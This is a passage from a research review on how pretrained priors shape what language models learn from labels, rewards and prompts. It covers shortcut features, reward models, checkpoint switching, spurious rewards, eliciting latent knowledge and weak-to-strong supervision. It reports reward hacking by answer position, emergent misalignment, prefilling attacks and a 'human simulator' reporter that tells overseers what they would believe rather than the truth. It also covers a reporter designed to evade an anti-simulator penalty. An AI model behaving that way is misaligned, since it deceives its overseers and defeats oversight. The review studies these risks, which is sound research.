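Description length also suggests an exchange rate between extractability and evidence. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $h$ costs $L(h)$ bits to describe, and after that each of the $N$ labels costs $c(h)$ bits on average:

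$$\text{total}(h) = L(h) + N\,c(h)$$

$L(h)$ acts like a prior in which each extra bit halves a rule's probability. When two rules fit the data equally well, $L(h)$ alone determines which one is preferred.

Now suppose that the intended rule is always right and a shortcut is wrong on a share $p$ of the examples. The best the shortcut can do is to predict each label with confidence $1-p$, which costs $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per label. The intended rule costs nothing per label, so it wins once

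$$N > \frac{L(\text{intended}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{H(p)}$$

| Share of examples where the shortcut is wrong | Training examples needed if the intended rule costs 300 bits more | If it costs 3,000 bits more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | About 26,000 | About 260,000 |
| 1% | About 3,700 | About 37,000 |
| 5% | About 1,050 | About 10,500 |

A feature that takes ten times as many bits can still win if there is ten times as much data, or if a larger share of the examples are counterexamples. In the 300-bit column, the number of counterexamples goes from about 26 to 37 to 52, while the total number of examples changes much more. In theory, the number of counterexamples therefore matters more than their share of the data. The experiments with language models can't confirm this, because Warstadt and Lovering kept the size of the training set roughly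 constant, so the number and the share rose together.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour was an easy clue to learn but an unreliable one, and as the amount of data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape roughly as predicted. The theory also predicts that more data can hurt. The images carried watermarks that were very informative but hard to learn. With enough data, it becomes worth relying on the watermarks too, but a network that does so fails when they change.

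A network may also fail to find the rule with the shortest description. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers to compute whether a hidden subset of the bits in a string contains an odd number of ones, which is harder for longer strings. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformers more distinct examples sometimes lowered their final accuracy, because they learned more slowly. The effect shrank but did not disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. Simpler networks without attention learned the hardest features better as the data grew, though they were less robust to noisy labels. Whether a feature is extractable therefore depends partly on the architecture.

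### The same competition in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated Lovering's experiment with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the result. The model received reward for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

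Without counterexamples, the model earned more reward on the disambiguating prompts when the intended feature was more extractable. With the easiest intended features, the model stopped relying on the spurious feature alone without any counterexamples. With three harder ones, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. In the last case, where the intended feature was a count of spaces, the model began to fail on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. This would have earned a fairly high reward, because negative text was the right response to three quarters of the training prompts.

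Results were mixed on prompts that had only the intended feature, which may be because the training data included no such prompts. It contained prompts with both features, with neither, and with only the spurious feature. These rule out "respond to the spurious feature", but they fit "respond only when both features are present" just as well as the intended rule. Only prompts with the intended feature alone could distinguish those two rules. Lovering and colleagues' experiments with real language had the same gap, because sentences with only the intended feature were often hard to construct, so some models that appeared to succeed may also have required both features. Warstadt's disambiguating examples included some with only the grammatical feature and some with only the surface feature, so they also rule out requiring both.

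### Competition between features in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every text with label 1 was a positive film review and every text with label 0 was a negative restaurant review. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over the other feature, whether that was topic, length or punctuation.

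The base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had additional training to follow instructions, differed on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the labels also matched whether the text came from a government document or from fiction, davinci went by the source of the text on 88% of the cases where the two features gave different answers, while text-davinci-002 did so on only 29%. The instruction training may explain the difference, but the two models also had different pretraining data. On toxic comments, neither model showed a clear preference.

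Si and colleagues then replaced half the examples in each prompt with disambiguating ones. This raised the use of the intended feature by an average of 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the feature. It worked best when the model had no strong preference or already favored the intended feature. When the intended feature was whether the two sentences shared their words, the eight disambiguating examples raised text-davinci-002's use of it from 39% to only 52%. They made almost no difference for davinci.

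If a model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, eight clear counterexamples at ten to one each would multiply the odds by 100 million, which should overcome even a strong prior. But Si and colleagues suggest that models learn from prompts partly by recognising a familiar task, rather than by working out the relation between inputs and labels. This would explain why hints about the task sometimes worked better than disambiguating examples. Adding a short explanation to each example raised text-davinci-002's use of the non-standard features by 34 points on average, compared with 21 for disambiguating examples.

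### Letting the model choose the examples

A developer who doesn't know which features are competing can't easily write examples that distinguish them. The method that Tamkin and colleagues tested on bird photographs doesn't require this knowledge, because it selects for labeling the inputs where the model's predictions are least certain.

With the same number of labels, this raised average accuracy on the birds by 11 percentage points over random selection, and by 25 points on birds whose background didn't match. The advantage grew as mismatched birds became rarer and random selection became less likely to find them. The advantage was much smaller for text. When RoBERTa predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, accuracy rose by about 1 point on average, and random selection needed 1.3 times as many labels to match it.

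The method did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, on images of tissue samples and satellite photographs, which look very different from the pretraining images. It also depends on reasonably accurate labels and on a pool that contains examples that distinguish the competing features. If every water bird in the pool is on water, there is no informative picture to label. Because the method selects examples the model is uncertain about, it could also miss the problem when the model is already confident in the wrong feature.

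### Representing a feature without using it

A model represents a feature if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses the feature if its answers depend on it. Many of Warstadt's models represented the grammatical features well enough to pass the tests when no surface feature competed with them, but didn't use those features when a surface feature fit equally well. In Lovering's sentence tasks, BERT and T5 likewise sometimes relied on the rival feature, even though they learned every intended feature almost perfectly on its own.

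Training can also weaken the losing feature. In experiments with networks trained from scratch, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that the feature that was easiest to read out before training tended to win. The losing features became harder to read out during training, sometimes even when they predicted the label perfectly, but they often remained partly readable. Finding a feature in the activations after training therefore doesn't show that it won.

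A more direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to suppress it and see whether the output changes. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) reports such a test on language models including Llama 3.1 8B. Some features found by sparse autoencoders reliably tracked whether the model's answer was wrong, but suppressing them had no measurable effect on its accuracy or confidence. Suppressing features that tracked uncertainty severely reduced its accuracy. The model may still use the error-tracking features in a way this intervention missed.

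### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in these competition experiments are small and old by current standards. There is less evidence on newer models, and it covers only parts of the earlier findings.

The closest match is an experiment in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples. In every example, the answer equalled both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. For the test input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test cases and the second on 34.7%. Ambiguous examples therefore still led to a preference in a model of this size, but not a complete one. The reason for the preference is unclear, because the first number was always in Chinese numerals and the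 second in English words, and the first rule adds while the second subtracts. The model could have favoured a position, a script or an operation.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to diagnose patients from written cases, some of which included a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of those training cases. On test cases with misleading suggestions, the model's accuracy fell to 37%, compared with 66% on the same cases without suggestions. The model seems to have learned to follow the suggestions, a shortcut, over the intended feature, even though 30% of the suggestions in training were wrong. This may be because the suggestions fit the data better than the clinical details, which alone gave the model only 66% accuracy. If so, the two features did not fit equally well.

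*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models from several families on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, even on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Further training with the correct answer in varying positions reversed the change, but unevenly. The learned reliance on position agrees with the earlier results, since position is about as easy to extract as a feature can be. The experiment didn't test whether extractability, measured before training, would have predicted how many counterexamples each model needed.

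## The same feedback on different pretrained models

If pretraining supplies the prior, two differently pretrained models could learn different concepts from the same feedback. The feedback favours one concept over another by roughly the same amount for both models, so any difference in what they learn would have to come from the models themselves. Researchers have compared models from different companies this way, as well as copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining.

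### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The reward model's scores should reflect people's choices, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the scores also reflect the original language model. They had ten highly ranked reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions about the best or worst thing ever. They used a psychology dictionary to sort the words into agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "family"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher; for the worst thing, the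 pattern reversed.

Those ten models came from several developers who used different data. To hold the feedback constant, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Training on 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between either of these models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

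One plausible reason for such large numbers is that few preference pairs concern love or freedom. Each pair would then be very weak evidence about which of the two to value, and by the odds formula a prior can persist through tens of thousands of such pairs.

The difference also shows up before any preference training, in the probabilities that the language models give to these words. Christian and colleagues expressed it as a reward. For any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second if a developer trained on it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

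$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + k \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and $k$ is a positive constant. The log ratio was weighted so that words neither model would produce counted for little. Of about 85,000 tokens scored for turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" scored lowest.

The models in this calculation had already gone through their companies' instruction training, as had the models that Christian and colleagues turned into reward models. Some of the difference could therefore come from that training. But the purely pretrained versions show the same contrast in how they rank the agency and communion words, so pretraining is the more likely source.

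### One model at different points in pretraining

Llama and Gemma differ in data, size and architecture, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the differences by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during a single pretraining run. It uses OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. It leaves out midtraining, so every checkpoint in a run had learned from random samples of the same data.

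In six tests, a shallow pattern and the underlying task lead to different answers. In five of them, the feedback is a set of examples in the prompt, and every checkpoint gets the same examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Test question | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | A favourable review | Positive | Negative |
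| Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | A problem with a different answer | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, correctly labelled | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| None | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 unremarkable facts about Hitler, without his name | Who is your doctor? | None in particular | Theo Morell |

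The Mercury question tests whether a model has learned "true" or "sounds true". Both concepts fit an example like "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and sounds false. They give different answers for surprising facts and for misconceptions, such as frogs being reptiles. The swapped labels are a different case because the examples contradict the usual meaning of "positive". A checkpoint that still calls a favourable review positive is following its prior rather than the examples.

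As pretraining progressed, the models switched back and forth between the shallow answers and the intended ones, often abruptly, which Wen and colleagues call mode-hopping. On the sums with successive answers, OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Later checkpoints were also not reliably better at separating what is true from what sounds true. In the test with Hitler's biography, the same model named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on further questions about his life swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

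Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Training a model on code with security holes can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment). Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining on such code, then measured the change in the probability of harmful answers to general questions. The same code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining progressed. So whether this narrow fine-tuning has a broad effect depends on more than the training examples.

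#### What could cause the switching

Noisy measurement seems an unlikely cause of the switching. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable across checkpoints, and accuracy on the classification tasks with correct labels stayed between 80% and 100%, as Wen and colleagues reported in an earlier version. Scoring each answer as right or wrong can exaggerate small changes, but the switching persisted when they compared the probabilities of the two answers.

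They also trained a checkpoint for one more step, and its answers barely changed, even with a very large learning rate. This rules out the explanation that any single batch of data could switch the model's answers, but the switching could still come from drift over the many steps between two checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, compete for limited capacity. On their account, shallow circuits form early and more general ones have to displace them, and which kind dominates during a stretch of pretraining may depend on the data in that stretch. In a small test, they continued pretraining a 32B checkpoint on data that had encouraged either the shallow pattern or the intended answers in the original run. The model settled into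 whichever behavior the data had encouraged, but it kept switching between the two when trained on randomly chosen data.

That is decent evidence that the data matter, but it covers only one arithmetic test and doesn't show that capacity is what limits the model. It is also a little odd that the data matter so much, because the developers had shuffled them, so one stretch of 20 billion tokens should look much like the next.

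Whatever the cause, a checkpoint's prior seems specific to the concepts involved and even to the kind of text, rather than shallow in general. With swapped labels, results across checkpoints were strongly correlated between paraphrases of the same dataset, but the correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and near zero between sentiment and topic classification.

Nobody has yet found a good way to predict from a checkpoint's internals which concept it will learn. Wen and colleagues tried several measures of how complex the activations and gradients are. When they chose the best layer for each measure, average correlations with accuracy were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 when its best layer was chosen too.

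#### What remains after post-training

These differences would matter less if later training erased them. To check whether it does, Wen and colleagues gave the same further training to two 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint was robust to 53% of prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the later one to 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on these two measures than the final checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining, although the extra training improved performance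 on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data. The difference between checkpoints can therefore persist after 50,000 fine-tuning examples, but these two were chosen for being extreme, so they don't show how large it usually is.

### Reinforcement learning and the formats a model already knows

In reinforcement learning, two models given the same questions and reward rule can still learn from different data, because each generates its own responses. A model gets no reward for a behaviour it never produces.

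In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this with small models they pretrained themselves. The pretraining data included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each have solutions in their own style of Python code, while OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics questions, whatever the format.

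The models almost always converged on one format, often within a single pass over the questions. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats. The models usually converged on the most accurate format, as expected, since it earns more reward. For example, one model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but converged on TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then pretrained another model with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1. It began with a similar split and was also more accurate with TinyGSM, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and did worse overall. So neither how often a model uses a format nor how accurate it is with that format fully measures the prior.

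A more direct approach is to change only the prior. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, fine-tuned models either to produce a certain film quotation or to avoid it, then rewarded them for producing it exactly. Models trained to produce the quotation learned quickly. Those trained to avoid it never produced it, so they received no reward and learned nothing. Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B began with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned, while Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and did not learn.

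Clay and colleagues also found that partial credit for near misses can overcome this limit, because it lets a model improve towards a behaviour it almost never produces at first. A very low prior is decisive mainly when the feedback rewards only complete success.

### Rewards that carry no information

A reward assigned by coin toss gives no evidence for any concept, so what a model learns from it must come from something other than the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models on mathematics problems with such rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and gained 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Rewarding it only for matching wrong answers raised its score by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under these rewards.

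Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to some models' habit of writing Python code while solving a problem, even though they couldn't run it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This helped because the model was much better at mathematics when it wrote code. Other models either did worse when they wrote code or didn't write it at all.

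| Model | Answers with Python before training | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without it | Effect of making every answer begin with a promise to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | Not applicable | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

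Random rewards push equally in both directions on average, so it is less clear why they should strengthen a habit at all. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in their training method that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Likely tokens therefore have more room to rise, which favours what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the steady rise in code disappeared, although some runs still improved or got worse by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in a February 2026 revision they gave clipping as the explanation and added that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

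#### Disputes about the explanation

Other researchers have challenged most of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination: the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes Qwen switching internally from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

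The starting scores are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a better prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score. Part of the improvement from training may therefore have only made up for a poor prompt.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes them to the model's strength, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The code habit can't be the whole explanation either, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks where it almost never wrote code.

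In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of the pretrained model. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of midtraining, on exactly the same saved responses and random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and repeated the training 16 times for each combination.

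| Who wrote the responses | Average gain of the pretraining checkpoint | Average gain of the midtraining checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Midtraining checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from either set of responses, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain its larger gain. The test problems were new, so leakage is an unlikely explanation too. However, the average hides a lot of variation. In one run, responses from the weaker checkpoint raised the stronger one from 13.5% to 80%.

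The effect also appeared and disappeared across checkpoints. When twelve midtraining checkpoints learned from their own responses under random rewards, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. This looks similar to mode-hopping, though nobody has tested whether they have the same cause. The variation also means that a result for "OLMo 2" may hold only for a particular checkpoint and task.

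Clay and colleagues add that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. On a narrow set of mathematics questions, random rewards can strengthen correct answers that are already likely, but on a broad mixture they make the model's output more random and its performance worse. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open. Even so, most of the competing explanations attribute the gains to something the model had before it was trained on the rewards.

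### Larger models

Larger models seem to learn the intended concept more often, but not more stably. OLMo 3 7B was in some ways the steadier of the two OLMo models that Wen and colleagues tested, because it kept giving shallow answers, staying near 0% on one letter-counting task throughout pretraining. The 32B model gave the intended answer more often but could suddenly lose the ability. Apertus 70B also switched between intended and shallow answers. Larger models did behave more consistently across datasets, but they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal amounts of pretraining computation instead of equal numbers of tokens.

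A larger model can also learn a different concept. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of all three collections. The smaller model converged on TinyGSM code and the larger one on ordinary language. The larger model did so even though, at the start, it used ordinary language least often and was more accurate with TinyGSM code.

Inherited values may become more pronounced as models get larger. Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models in 21 pairings, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than Gemma did, and with one exception the gap grew as either model got larger. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models only at 2 and 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger ones would need more preference data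 to close the gap.

More pretraining text isn't a reliable remedy either. Warstadt and colleagues found that models pretrained on more text needed fewer disambiguating examples to follow grammar, but they tested amounts of text at least a factor of ten apart, so they would have missed any switching in between. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an instruction-tuned OLMo model with 1 billion parameters did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2.3 trillion. Those benchmarks measure ability rather than which of two rival concepts the model learned, but the result agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that the latest checkpoint is not always the best one to fine-tune.

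## The intended concept or the supervisor's judgement

Labels from people could always follow either the property the developer cares about, such as truth or human values, or what the labellers would say about it. People wrote most of the pretraining text, so a model may well represent both. Which one it learns matters most when the model represents facts that its supervisors don't know, because their labels will then include mistakes that it could correct or copy.

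### The case for alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) argues that there is a modest chance that a model will learn the intended concept without any special effort. A model that predicts the world well must contain information about human values, because values affect what people do. But a simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that information too, and nobody could read the person's values off it. For feedback to work, the model must represent human values in a form that is easier to find, such as a single direction in its activations. Wentworth calls this a simple embedding.

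The next premise is that pretraining tends to produce simple embeddings. Networks trained only to predict often embed "tree" as a single neuron or direction. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. We can't infer anything about other trees from the exact positions of one tree's molecules, but we can from the fact that it is a tree. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it uses summaries like this. Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that values are one component of it, much as branching patterns are a component of "tree". Wentworth therefore gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values.

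Feedback then has to pick out that concept, and Wentworth's hope depends on that feedback being noisy. Any data collected on what people want are only a proxy for what they want. If the data are noisy enough, human values fit them about as well as anything the model could work out from them, so the model can score well by using the concept it already has. With cleaner data, it could learn how the labels were produced and score better by modelling that process. The data therefore have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the labelling process, and Wentworth grants that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

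Wentworth puts the chance of success at 10 to 20% if the embedding is simple. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7 to 14%. The essay's overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the model would have to help align its successors.

The description-length formula from the section on competing features shows how the window could close. Suppose that modelling the labellers takes 3,000 more bits than using the concept of human values, and that the labellers depart from their values on 5% of examples in ways a model of them would predict. Modelling the labellers then becomes the shorter description after about 10,500 labels, as in that section's table. If the 5% were random errors, modelling the labellers would never become the shorter description.

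The obvious objection is that a good predictor will also have a concept of what people say about values, and probably several, one for each group of people. Feedback records what people say, so one of these concepts is likely to fit it better than human values do. Wentworth agrees, and has said that the 10 to 20% basically came from this. The objection also undermines the example's 3,000 bits. A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people say, so modelling the labellers might take hardly any more bits than the intended concept, or even fewer, and then there would be no window.

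### The human simulator

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the same problem for questions of fact and called it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In its example, a model guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what a camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about the scene. The developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to check.

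*Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two things the reporter could learn. A direct translator would find where the model represents the diamond's location and report it in human terms. A human simulator would use only the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would conclude, and report that. If a thief put a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is safe.

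The intended concept and the supervisor's judgement are rivals because they give the same answers on every scene that people can check. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it predicts the mistakes too. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an introduction for general readers, points out that even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because both rules fit them. Which rule the model learns would then depend on the prior, which could favour either one. Direct translation might be easy if the model represents the diamond's location much as people do, and very hard if it represents the world in terms that no human uses.

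ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to penalise the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the model's internal state, since a human simulator ignores everything except the video. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed, picks one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, and answers as if it were real. Its answers could vary as much as the developers liked without giving any more information about the diamond. This trick is also much simpler than direct translation if simulating a human is. Another idea is to remove the model's concepts of what people say before giving it any feedback, but that requires finding all of them.

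ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough for it to reject a proposal. We can't infer from a counterexample how often training would produce a human simulator, so we need experiments to find that out.

### Replacing the human with a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed an experiment in which a small language model plays the part of the human. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. They then fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tune the larger model on correct labels, which gives the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much better:

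$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

A student can have a high PGR and still copy many of its supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly, a student could reach 75% accuracy by agreeing with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and correcting 45% of its mistakes, since $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.75$. It would still copy the other 55% of the mistakes. For this reason Burns and colleagues also measured how often students repeated their supervisors' errors.

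#### Results from the GPT-4 family

They used pretrained models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even across the widest gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
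| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Stays low |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so the students were not just imitating them. But the worst results came from the preference task, which is the closest of the three to learning human values.

With unlimited data, a student trained to match its supervisor should end up imitating it exactly, and the students showed signs of moving that way. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding the peak requires correct labels. This looks like Wentworth's window closing, as training on the labels first moves the student towards the intended concept and then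 towards the supervisor's version.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, but warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Pretraining on text written by people teaches a model to predict human mistakes, but not those of a smaller model.

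They tested this worry in a small way, using linear classifiers on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and barely improved on its accuracy. In another, the supervisor's labels were just as inaccurate but the errors were random, and the student was far more accurate than its labels. On the language tasks, they also kept the error rate fixed and put all the errors on the longest prompts, a very easy pattern to learn. Students then overfitted much faster. The description-length argument predicts these results, because only errors that the model can predict are evidence for the supervisor's concept.

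#### The confidence loss and concept saliency

The best method for the language tasks was to add a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly hurt smaller students. The method works when the student's own predictions lean towards the truth. If pretraining had made them lean towards what people would say, the term would presumably strengthen that instead.

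Burns and colleagues propose that a concept is easier to draw out when it is salient in the student, which they measure by how well a linear classifier can read it from the final activations. This measure is close to extractability, discussed in the section on competing features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels. The classifier reached 78% when the model was first fine-tuned on the weak labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the true concept easier to read out, even where the model's answers still followed the supervisor.

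Researchers can also make a concept more salient without using labels. Training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, while ignoring which responses people had preferred, raised PGR on the preference task by 10 to 20 points.

The results may also reflect leakage. The pretraining data probably included questions like those in the language tasks, with answers written by competent people, so the students may have needed little more than a reminder. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a vision model pretrained without category labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Leaked answers therefore can't fully explain the results, at least for images.

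### Which errors a student corrects

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when a student drops its supervisor's errors. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to representations that stay fixed. Let $y$ be the list of correct labels for $n$ training examples, and let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be (approximately) projections onto the patterns of labels that the weak and strong models can express with the main components of their representations. The gap between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling is then about

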